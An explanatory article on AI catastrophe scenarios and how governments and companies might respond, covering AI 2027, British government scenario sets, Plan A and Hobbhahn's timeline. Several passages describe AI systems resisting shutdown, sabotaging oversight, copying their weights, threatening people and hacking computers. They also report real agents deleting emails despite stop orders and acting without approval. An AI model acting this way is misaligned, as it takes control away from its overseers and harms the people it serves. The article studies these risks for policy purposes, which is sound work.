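# AI catastrophe scenarios and the response of institutions

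## What an AI catastrophe scenario is

An AI catastrophe scenario describes one way advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a disaster, specifying the actors, dates and causes. Researchers, forecasters, campaigners and civil servants write these scenarios, which range in length from a paragraph to a short book. Most cover the next few years or decades. In some, terrorists build a weapon with an AI model's help. Others describe a company losing control of its own system, or a foreign intelligence service stealing a model and running it.

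Much of the argument over these scenarios is about how people would respond to the danger. Critics hold that governments, companies and the public would do more about a visible danger than the scenarios assume. Defenders reply that the response will come too late, fail, or matter less than the technical problem of making AI safe. The institutional response is everything that governments, companies, courts, militaries, international bodies and the organised public do about a danger, before or after harm.

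A scenario can describe a plausible future without predicting it. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures", and it assigns no likelihood to any of its own.

### Predicting, warning and testing

People write AI catastrophe scenarios for three purposes, and the purpose is not always clear from the text alone. The first is to predict what will happen, taking everything into account, including efforts to prevent it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025), the best-known example of the genre, gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. The second is to warn of what will happen unless people act. The third is to test how a law, plan or agency would fare in a hypothetical future, which can be useful even if nobody thinks that future is likely. *Capability-Based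 Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) describes an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers, then examines who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers would be needed to stop it.

An AI catastrophe scenario can be read as a prediction, a warning or a policy test, and each reading is open to different criticism. Suppose a story has an AI system escape its developer's control in 2028, and no government responds until 2030. If the story is a prediction, a critic can fairly say that governments don't behave like that. (Critics call the habit of underrating what people will do about a foreseen disaster sleepwalk bias.) If it is a warning, it describes what would happen if nobody acted, so a critic has to argue that the danger would not arise even then, or that the action urged would not help. If it is a policy test,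 readers are meant to replace the inaction with responses of their own. The Government Office for Science leaves all intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios so that departments can try out their own. A fair criticism of a policy test is that its author picked the wrong futures. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of the US emergency agency FEMA involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

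Each added step makes a scenario less likely to happen in full, which counts against detailed scenarios as predictions. Five steps that each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, have about a 33 percent chance of all happening, and most scenarios have many more than five. People also tend to rate events as more likely once they have pictured them, a weakness that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, acknowledges in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). The low odds matter less for planning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a contingency without waiting for agreement on its odds.

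Anyone can check a scenario meant as a prediction once its date has passed, but one meant as a warning looks like a failed prediction if people heeded it.

Readers mix up these readings, and writers sometimes add to the confusion. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team explained, in a note added "to prevent misunderstandings", that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Inference Magazine's review recommended reading *AI 2027* both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convince. In the same team's next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The team labelled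 the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "new warning" in a headline.

The scenario is closest to a policy test. The team had said beforehand that it would write its recommendations as a story partly to find where they would fail. One failed when the draft had the United States and China agree to pause development, and the team realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. It then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build that technology.

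Conditional forecasts are one way to keep prediction and warning separate. They estimate how likely an event is if a stated condition holds, such as a safeguard being in place. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, because an official who is given only a 20 percent chance of disaster learns little about whether a particular course of action would change it.

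### Misuse, loss of control and unsanctioned deployment

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, a small group could use a biological design tool, an AI system for designing biological agents, to plan a pathogen, then produce and release the pathogen.

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside what its operators allow, and they cannot stop it or undo the result. Suppose a company lets a system run its research, and the system plants hidden flaws in the models it helps to train. The engineers find out only when those models are running power grids and payment networks, and by then they cannot remove the models without wrecking both.

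Unsanctioned deployment means running an AI system without the approval of the people responsible for it. The system might be a stolen copy, an insider might run it, or it might run on computers it was not authorised to use. For example, an employee might copy the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and sell them abroad. The buyer could then run the model on its own machines, without the safeguards that the developer was still building.

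Many loss-of-control scenarios result from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A system can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that gaining resources or continuing to run could help a system with its task even when neither is its goal, but adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself, and it may do little damage unless the people and safeguards around the system fail to control it.

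The pathways overlap. A thief who steals a model and then uses it to attack a hospital network has moved from unsanctioned deployment to misuse. In the example from Mengesha and colleagues, the model that copies itself onto rented computers is both out of control and running without permission. California's SB 53 (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced models, covers all three pathways in separate clauses: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading the control of its developer or user, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. The distinction is still useful for prevention, because checks on customers may stop a terrorist who wants to buy access but don't stop a thief who has a private copy.

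Writers also disagree about what counts as "loss of control." The evaluation group Apollo Research notes in its list of governance papers that some definitions require only the loss of reliable oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The group proposes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Emergency planners can respond to the costly cases, but they can only try to prevent the impossible ones or turn them into costly ones by making society more resilient.

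Some catastrophes fit none of the three pathways well. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a page of short examples for the Future of Life Institute, lists "systemic risks" alongside bad actors and rogue AI. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which interacting trading algorithms briefly erased about a trillion dollars of stock value, though nobody intended it. Other writers describe a slow catastrophe, in which AI takes over so much work that people lose their say in the economy, even though no single system breaks its rules.

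### The parts a scenario has to fill in

Every scenario needs a starting point, a speed of AI progress, actors with motives, a chain of events, a response and an end state. If the writer leaves one out, readers will fill it in differently.

A scenario's starting point determines how much time anyone has to react. *AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants, so it has to account for what governments do in each period after that. A scenario that opens with a superintelligence already built leaves out the years in which someone might have noticed what was happening.

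Scenarios also differ in how fast AI progresses. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, may be fast or slow. *AI 2027* describes AI systems going from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in one year, and gives a plausible range of up to about five times faster or slower. The change could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, so a legislature might have almost no time to respond or a full term.

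*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts scenarios of human extinction by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The AI Futures Project proposes testing whether the motives in a scenario make sense by checking that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. The group uses this test mainly against hopeful proposals, such as treaties whose signatories never look for a way to break out. It applies equally to pessimistic scenarios. If a government sees its own destruction approaching and does nothing, it is not following its incentives either, and the writer should explain why.

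For the chain of events, the simplest model comes from Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, who borrows it from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An event is a change in circumstances that releases it, and a consequence is what follows for the things people care about. Chin's cyberattack case looks like this, with the points where people can step in marked in brackets:

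```
              [developers limit what the model can do]
                              |
                              v
HAZARD        a model able to carry out cyberattacks
                              |
              [defenders strengthen their networks]
                              |
                              v
EVENT         an attacker uses the model in a cyberattack
                              |
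              [operators limit the damage]
                              |
                              v
CONSEQUENCE   crippled infrastructure, disrupted supply
              chains, more international conflict
```

Chin treats the model's ability as a hazard but not yet a harm, because defenders can also use the same skill. The nearest precedent is the Stuxnet worm, which involved no modern AI and reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant.

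A crippled power grid is still far from the end of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki extend the chain: the first effects spread on a large scale, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then recovery fails as well. They insist that each link needs its own argument. Proof that a model can break into computers supports only one early step. Blocking a step closes only the routes that pass through it, so showing that one scenario is far-fetched does not show that catastrophe is. Scenarios of sudden takeover offer the weakest support for their individual steps. Chin observes that their proponents seldom spell out the physical steps and instead argue that disaster is the default result once a superintelligence exists.

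The institutional response is the part of an AI catastrophe scenario that writers most often leave vague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to judge how severe various AI risks would be "with pragmatic mitigations in place". The survey described those mitigations only briefly, because a detailed description would have forced the experts to accept one guess about future policy. Without any description, some experts would have assumed the best possible response and others the worst, and nobody could have interpreted the differences between their answers. Readers of a scenario that omits the response also have to make their own assumptions about it, and their judgments of the scenario are just as hard to compare.

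Many responses begin with a warning shot, which is a visible incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger is real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the subject explains that the phrase comes from soldiers and police, who often fire such a shot as a last effort before escalation. A scenario has to specify whether a warning shot occurs and whether anybody heeds it.

Scenarios also differ in their end state. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three that writers tend to confuse: the death of every human, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say over the future and no way to regain it. Lesser disasters are also called catastrophes, but the thresholds vary. Chin reserves the word for harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global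 order. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The expert survey set its threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $100 billion. An incident that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53 could be a warning shot by Chin's standard, so two people who give very different odds of "an AI catastrophe" may only be defining it differently.

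### How the genre developed

Early scenarios, best known from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described a single project whose AI improves itself, perhaps in secret, until nobody can oppose it. This happens so fast that the rest of the world plays little part. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a narrative of the years up to 2026. It got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT. It helped inspire *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022), which goes decade by decade. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science consulted experts on the most advanced AI systems and drew up possible futures to 2030, and in April 2025 it published a full set as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Such sets describe several contrasting worlds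 instead of a single plot. Each world combines different outcomes of critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important and hard to foresee, such as how fast AI improves or how far countries cooperate. *AI 2027* appeared in the same month and returned to the single dated narrative, backed by far more numbers and with two alternative endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) followed in July with five futures for policymakers, including one in which progress stalls. By June 2026 the British government had already replaced its own set, because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023.

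## Scenarios written to test policies

Some scenario writers leave out the institutional response on purpose, so that readers can test a policy more cleanly against a future with no new policy in it. For example, a civil servant might want to know whether a licensing scheme would cope with very capable AI. If the scenario already contains a new regulator and emergency powers, they can't tell what the licences would have achieved alone.

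*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contains five futures written "policy off", meaning that the UK government introduces no new measures to steer AI in any of them. GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action.

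### How the British government builds its scenarios

GO-Science drew up its first set of scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts contributed through workshops and reviews. The team first listed 27 uncertain factors, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and how much conflict there would be in the world. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

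Next, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty in 2030. For capability, the low extreme was a system that responds to requests under human oversight and cannot improve itself. The high extreme was an early artificial general intelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts without human input. The team admitted that limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes was unrealistic, but doing so kept the number of futures manageable. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

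The team then checked each outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that seemed incoherent or especially implausible, which left 13. Experts voted on those, and the five that looked most diverse and interesting became full narratives. Because the experts chose for variety, their vote doesn't indicate which futures are likely.

The June 2026 edition from the Government Office for Science has six uncertainties. After comments from reviewers, the office separated job losses from adoption, since businesses can use AI heavily without replacing many workers. It also rewrote all five stories, basing four on scenarios in the first set. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is new. In it, AI can do most remote work, allied countries agree on safety standards, and the economy booms. The office added it to balance risks and opportunities, relaxing the earlier rule against favourable futures.

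Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than the AI of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
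| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a policy-off method includes assumptions about institutions, which the team makes when deciding which outcomes go together. The 2026 edition links high capability to low security and low cooperation, on the grounds that safety measures tend to lag behind and powerful AI encourages an arms race. It also notes that powerful AI could instead push countries to cooperate.

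These judgments shape the final set. In the first edition, a scenario called Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge had the top score for capability and a 4 for safety. For 2026 the office merged it with a more dangerous scenario and cut the safety score to 1. The set therefore no longer includes a world where AI is far more capable than human experts and mostly stays under control. A department that wants to test its plans against such a world has to write its own scenario.

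### What happens in Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automated AI research has sped up progress. During training, the top American system has acquired goals of resisting control and gaining influence, which nobody intended or noticed. Its operators give it control over critical systems. It covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server. The incidents look isolated and the fixes appear to work, but the system's reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check.

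Competition is the main reason nobody steps in. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and China, close behind, has nationalised its AI sector. Governments take greater risks because even a small lead could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack. In the United States, the pressure to stay ahead outweighs the concerns people raise about safety. Mass protests don't change the course of events.

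The narrative stops in 2030, before any catastrophe. In a short outlook to 2040, the office adds that the AI could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, which in the most extreme case could threaten humanity's existence.

The Government Office for Science defends scenarios without likelihoods by arguing that more data and probability calculations can't resolve uncertainty this deep. A simpler reason to leave likelihoods out is that the British government will do something about AI before 2030, so the probability of a future in which it does nothing would be of little use. A conditional forecast could still help, such as an estimate of how likely Take-Off becomes if Britain adds no new policy.

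Officials can run an existing plan through all five futures, or choose a future they want and work backwards from it. They can also add a shock, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across everything it might do. The Department of Health and Social Care extended three of the scenarios, including Take-Off, further into the future. It assumed very capable AI would exist and asked how the health service would deploy it, govern it and get value from it. Interviews with clinicians, regulators and people in the AI sector tested whether the results were credible. The published case study describes this procedure but names no policy that changed because of it.

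### A plan written as a story

The AI Futures Project took the opposite approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*. It wrote a very strong institutional response into the story and then worked out what would follow. The response is only a recommendation, but the group presents its later effects as predictions.

The response is a 2029 deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a guide by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how it works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Most of those are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other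 is doing.

The missing 1.5 percent limits how long the deal can last. The group calculates that a country secretly training AI on its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the two governments have to finish their work before then. In the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the middle of the decade they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on making superintelligence safe.

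In Plan A, America makes only good choices, by what Astral Codex Ten calls "narrative fiat", while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from cheating. This is a fair way to test the treaty, because a treaty that collapsed even with a perfectly wise America would be a bad one, but it can't show that America would sign. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten dismissed the scenario as a wish-list for this reason. The objection is relevant because Plan A is more than a test. It also calls its plan "plausible enough to aim for", and that claim depends partly on how likely the plan is to be adopted.

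Plan A is an example of what the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny, which means testing a proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. If the proposal is that America should beat China to artificial general intelligence, the story has to cover the year after America wins, while China is racing to catch up. Many supporters of the idea have no plan for that year. If the proposal is to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, they might move into manual work, but then the writer has to estimate how long automated researchers would need to solve robotics.

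The group's example of legal liability shows a limit of the method, which is that the verdict on a policy depends heavily on the scenario the examiner picks. The group imagines a company, two months ahead of a Chinese rival, that doesn't know whether its best AI is misaligned. The company can keep using the system and risk losing control, or shut it down and lose its lead. The threat of lawsuits does little to settle that choice, so liability fails the test. The group concedes that liability might do better where the main danger is misuse, because the courts would survive long enough to make the company pay. Even when a policy passes, the group doesn't consider that enough to approve it. It compares a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract.

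One reader of the AI Futures Project's article objected that governments often act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs, so a story in which they all follow their interests will mislead. The group replied that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor defies its incentives, but that the plan can survive if there is good reason to expect that behaviour. Another reader pointed out that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will comply without enforcement.

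Plan A has a gap of this kind, which a commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out. The US government never simply takes over the AI companies, although it has legal powers it could use and voters might welcome it. The British office's Take-Off scenario does include a partial takeover, through the public-private partnership.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, Kokotajlo also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks it more realistic that serious domestic regulation would come first and make the deal easier to reach. He was encouraged that, after Plan A came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for the government to have the power to slow AI development. Critics who say that scenarios underrate ordinary politics can fairly cite his view,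 since he co-wrote the scenario and it was designed to be optimistic about government.

### Putting numbers on invented disasters

Officials cannot learn from the British scenarios or Plan A how much to spend on preventing a given disaster. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose working this out by pairing invented catastrophes with insurers' estimates. They worry that analysts who rely on past incidents will assume nothing worse can happen.

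Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers receive a precise description of an attack that has never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and estimate what it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for AI. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a nonprofit, would write a detailed story of a disaster. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate the damage and, unlike in the terrorism programme, the probability of the event over a given period. The agency would combine their figures with estimates from real incidents, publish the result along with the story, and then repeat the process with a new story.

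The proposal's central calculation is how much expected loss an analyst misses by studying only past incidents. A disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion (both figures are made up) adds $500 million a year to expected losses. If the analyst has a one in five chance of thinking of this disaster anyway, the analyst misses four-fifths of that loss on average, or $400 million a year. In the paper's notation, the missed loss is (1 − π)λξ, where π is the chance of noticing the risk without the exercise, λ is how often the disaster happens and ξ is the average damage.

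This calculation favours the proposal from the start, because it measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimates, which could be wrong and can't be checked without a real disaster. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes, but in their basic model the mistakes average out to zero, which makes the total less certain without pushing it up or down. One vivid story could frighten all the underwriters into guessing too high. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety" and recommend keeping the storytellers independent of the underwriters. That should stop a storyteller's fears from setting the price directly, but it won't help much if both groups have absorbed the same fears from elsewhere.

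Pricing a disaster also requires accounting for how institutions would respond. An underwriter can't estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack without guessing whether the developer would block the request or the police would catch the attacker. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want stories that identify the points where a different action would have prevented the disaster. An underwriter could price a policy-off scenario only by assuming that the government does nothing.

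### Where leaving out the response causes trouble

A scenario that leaves out government policy is misleading when quoted as a prediction, because the omission looks like a claim that governments will do nothing. The Government Office for Science concludes that AI could cause serious and even existential harms "without government intervention". If a newspaper or a minister drops those three words, a statement about the need for policy reads as a forecast of disaster.

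Counting scenarios to estimate probability is just as misleading. Unemployment reaches or passes recession levels in two of the five 2026 futures, but that doesn't give it a 40 percent chance. All five of the earlier futures are troubled because their authors left out the untroubled ones. The 2026 edition makes the mistake easier by mixing its stories with flat statements about the future, such as that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". Clear labelling helps. *Advanced AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, attaches a section of assumptions to each of its five scenarios and gives each one two endings.

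Leaving out the British government's actions while scripting everyone else's is mostly reasonable for a British department. The department can change British policy and little else, and GO-Science warned in its first set of scenarios against overstating the influence of any single government. The department has to take American and Chinese decisions as given and plan around them. The design would suit the US government far less well. The leading AI companies in these scenarios are mostly American, so a scenario without US policy would leave out the government with the most power over those companies.

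The design doesn't work for policies that Britain adopts jointly with other countries. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes nations (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom) have agreed on shared safety standards. The scenario is supposed to contain no British policy, but Britain has presumably joined this agreement, so an official can't use the scenario to find out what joining would achieve. Two versions, one with Britain in the agreement and one without, would solve the problem.

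An annex to the 2026 edition extends the omission beyond Britain. It assumes that in all five scenarios, neither regulation nor public backlash anywhere has stopped AI from taking the course described. That is a claim about how other governments and the public behave, and the need for a clean policy test doesn't justify it. Take-Off relies on this claim most. In that scenario, Washington carries on despite a leaked memo about an attempted escape and protests in the streets. The office attributes this to the pressure of the race and the system's skill at deception, but critics can reasonably ask whether those would be enough.

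## Scenarios in which society reacts too weakly

Some authors include society's reaction in their scenarios but make it weak because they think people would react that way. The clearest example is *The next decades might be wild*, which the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published in December 2022. In his story, AI systems kill people, hack computers and try to escape, but society keeps building better ones.

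### Hobbhahn's timeline

A workshop on writing short stories about AI, led by Tamay Besiroglu, helped inspire the piece. Hobbhahn assumed a 50% chance that by about 2036 the world would have enough computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. He found it hard to picture what that date would mean in practice, so he started with one capability, asked how it would change the world over the next few years, and repeated the exercise from there.

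The result is a forecast conditional on that date. The weak reaction is part of the forecast, so critics can fairly object if it seems unrealistic. Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details but thought the story was worth considering even if only 10 percent of it resembled reality.

| Period | What AI does | How society reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2030 | Assistants and specialised systems spread, and AI writes more than 90 percent of code | Officials chase scams, hacks and lawsuits, and pass no basic AI law |
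| 2030–2040 | Companies use AI everywhere, and robots take over physical work | Governments pass AI safety laws that achieve almost nothing |
| 2040–2050 | AI outperforms people in general, not only at single tasks, and produces over half of the world's output | Some rules improve oversight, but companies keep building systems that sometimes kill thousands |
| After 2050 | Systems at least as capable as human experts outnumber people | People have effectively given up control |

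Hobbhahn leaves the ending open. The world after 2050 could be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on what the AI systems want.

People in the story worry about AI, but the political response achieves very little. In the 2020s, a few politicians draft a law that would make companies check their systems for basic failures. By the time it passes, it also covers inequality, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. In the 2030s, the public demands regulation, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. But lawmakers struggle to define AI, have close ties to the companies and don't want to lose the tax revenue, so the laws they pass mainly improve their own approval ratings.

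In April 2023, less than four months after publishing, Hobbhahn added a note that his timeline was too long. He now expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030, and thought an AI would effectively be running a large company such as Google, regardless of who was legally in charge. A faster timeline gives legislatures less time to act and the public less time to get used to AI. The weak reaction in his scenario depends on people getting used to it.

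### Three incidents that change little

In Hobbhahn's scenario, the worst incident of the 2030s begins when hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, saying that everyone should benefit from it. Unidentified people then use the model to create a deadly virus, which they release at Dubai's airport. About 1,000 people die before the virus burns out, because it kills its victims faster than it spreads. Hobbhahn adds that a slightly different virus could have killed up to two billion. The incident combines unsanctioned deployment of the model with misuse. The public condemns the hackers, who promise to continue. No major law follows, because the virus killed "only" 1,000 people, and people forget the incident after a week.

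In another incident, a personal assistant model sends messages to lonely people in fringe internet communities, many of whom live near its data centre. Its operators turn it off at once. After a year, investigators conclude that it was probably building a cult whose members would break in and copy its weights, because good security had stopped it from accessing the weights over the internet. This is an attempt at unsanctioned deployment by a misaligned system, but not a loss of control, because the operators can still turn the system off. Hundreds of cult members still believe that the model was conscious and that the government made up the story.

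In the third case, a medical model has the task of lengthening healthy human life. Human scientists run their trials too slowly for that goal, so the model threatens them, hacks a large computer cluster and tries to recruit strangers online for an unspecified experiment. It resists shutdown until people destroy the whole facility. Of the three cases, this is the closest to loss of control, although people regain control in the end. It is also unsanctioned deployment, because the model hacked the cluster.

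In both cases where a model goes wrong by itself, people on the spot respond fairly well. They shut the system down, and investigators work out what happened. But Hobbhahn describes no wider response, such as a recall of similar models or a halt to training. He writes that many other incidents of this size go unexplained and the public forgets them as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022".

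### The public gets used to incidents

Hobbhahn attributes the weak reaction to news audiences, who don't change even as technology does. Damage worth billions of dollars stays in the news for a few days, until a story about a politician or celebrity replaces it.

The strongest argument for this view is that, by the time the virus appears in the story, people have already lived through years of AI failures, including bank errors that ruined families and a hedge fund's trading system that destroyed a pension fund. They survived all of them, while AI also brought new medicines and cheaper goods. They could therefore accept another incident as a risk of a useful technology, much as people accept road deaths as a risk of driving.

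Stefan Schubert, who coined the term sleepwalk bias, objected to the comparison with oil spills. People understand oil spills, he wrote, so a spill makes them angry but doesn't normally make them fear a wave of further spills. He expected a very different reaction to an AI disaster, because AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year. Matthew Barnett later used Hobbhahn's story as an example of what he calls inattentive humanity, the assumption that society will ignore AI risk or barely address it.

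Part of Schubert's objection would weaken by the 2030s, because AI would no longer be new, but his point about its growing power would still hold. It is harder for people to get used to a danger that keeps growing than to one that stays the same size, because surviving the last incident is little evidence about the next.

Oil spills are also a poor example of forgetting. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for months and broke up the agency that had regulated it. Journalists moved on long before regulators and courts did, whereas in Hobbhahn's story all three would have to lose interest.

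If habituation is the reason for a weak reaction, later incidents should bring fewer inquiries, lawsuits and new rules than earlier ones that did similar harm. Short news coverage isn't enough to show this. A strong law passed after a disaster on the scale of the Dubai virus would count heavily against the theory. (A later section looks at how governments have reacted to real incidents since 2023.)

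### Institutions make basic mistakes

Public concern achieves little if the organisations in charge can't do simple things properly. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) is an essay about this possibility (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Its author starts with a list of embarrassing incidents at leading companies:

- A coding error at OpenAI reversed the signal that told a model which answers were good. Human raters had been giving very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.
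- The director of alignment at a Meta AI lab connected an AI agent to a real email account. It began deleting messages and ignored instructions to stop, so the director had to run to the computer to halt it.
- Another agent at Meta posted bad advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, which temporarily gave staff access to data they weren't authorised to see.

Most stories of an AI takeover feature an extraordinarily clever AI because they assume that the people defending against it are at least fairly competent. If the defenders are less competent than that, a much less clever AI could succeed.

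For example, AI systems slightly better than human scientists might work with human sympathisers on a supervirus. The work is slow and needs many experiments, and the group describes some of it on public blogs. The people who notice can't stop it, and those who could are busy, believe lobbyists who say the danger is exaggerated, or are helping the group. The essay also imagines a government ordering a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt competitiveness, and a company rejecting a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 percent.

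The author accepts that the usual, more sophisticated scenarios may be more likely, but reasonably complains that hardly anyone has worked through the stupid ones. The examples show that skilled people at rich companies make elementary mistakes with AI, but are much weaker evidence of how a government would respond to an obvious threat to its population. The author chose them because they were embarrassing and did not count the occasions when checks worked. In the first two cases, somebody noticed the problem before it did serious damage.

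One reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful, and therefore more competent. The author shared this hope and thought that most futures in which humanity survives include an event like this. Another reader pointed out that AI development also depends on competence. If AI fills the world's software with security holes and nobody can trust the latest chip designs, research may stall before any system can kill everyone. Incompetence would then make large disasters more likely, but extinction perhaps less likely.

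Evidence for this explanation would be mistakes that continued after the people responsible knew about them. A company might repeat a failure it had already investigated, or a regulator with the facts and the legal power might leave a cheap fix unused. The closest example in the essay comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who said that after a major security incident he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient", that the personnel department criticised him for it, and that OpenAI later fired him. This is one side of a dispute, but it describes the right kind of failure, because the company had been warned and, by his account, acted against the person who warned it.

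### Too many problems arrive at once

Even competent institutions can fail when they have too much to deal with. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which AI causes many separate harms that make each other worse. These harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.

The philosopher Bales sets aside the usual reasons for expecting people to lose. In his model, power stays spread among many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues a single goal without limit. Society should therefore have a decent chance to respond, and Bales asks how it might still fail.

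Bales argues that AI causes several harms, that these harms interact, and that the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales thinks that together the problems would cause much more harm than the sum of what each would cause by itself. A health service that could cope with either a cyberattack or an epidemic might collapse if both came in the same month.

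Bales gives four ways in which one harm could weaken the response to others:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest. People who expected to join the elite and couldn't may try to overthrow it, with support from everyone else who has lost out.
- Emergencies use up money, staff and attention. Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and repeated disasters can leave communities exhausted and defeatist.
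- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening, let alone what to do about it.

A society in this state could end up under a few extremely powerful rulers or companies, or hand most decisions to competing AI systems. A power-seeking AI would also be able to take over more easily. Bales thinks there are decent answers to the standard takeover argument if society is in its present condition, but weaker ones if it is already in crisis.

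He claims only that such a future is plausible enough to study, and compares his approach to that of NASA engineers listing ways a mission could fail. He acknowledges that AI might strengthen cyber defence and help governments work better, and that dramatic accidents might encourage careful regulation, which would reduce other harms too. But he deliberately leaves out most such possibilities because he wants to examine a case that goes badly. Anyone estimating how likely the polycrisis is would have to include them.

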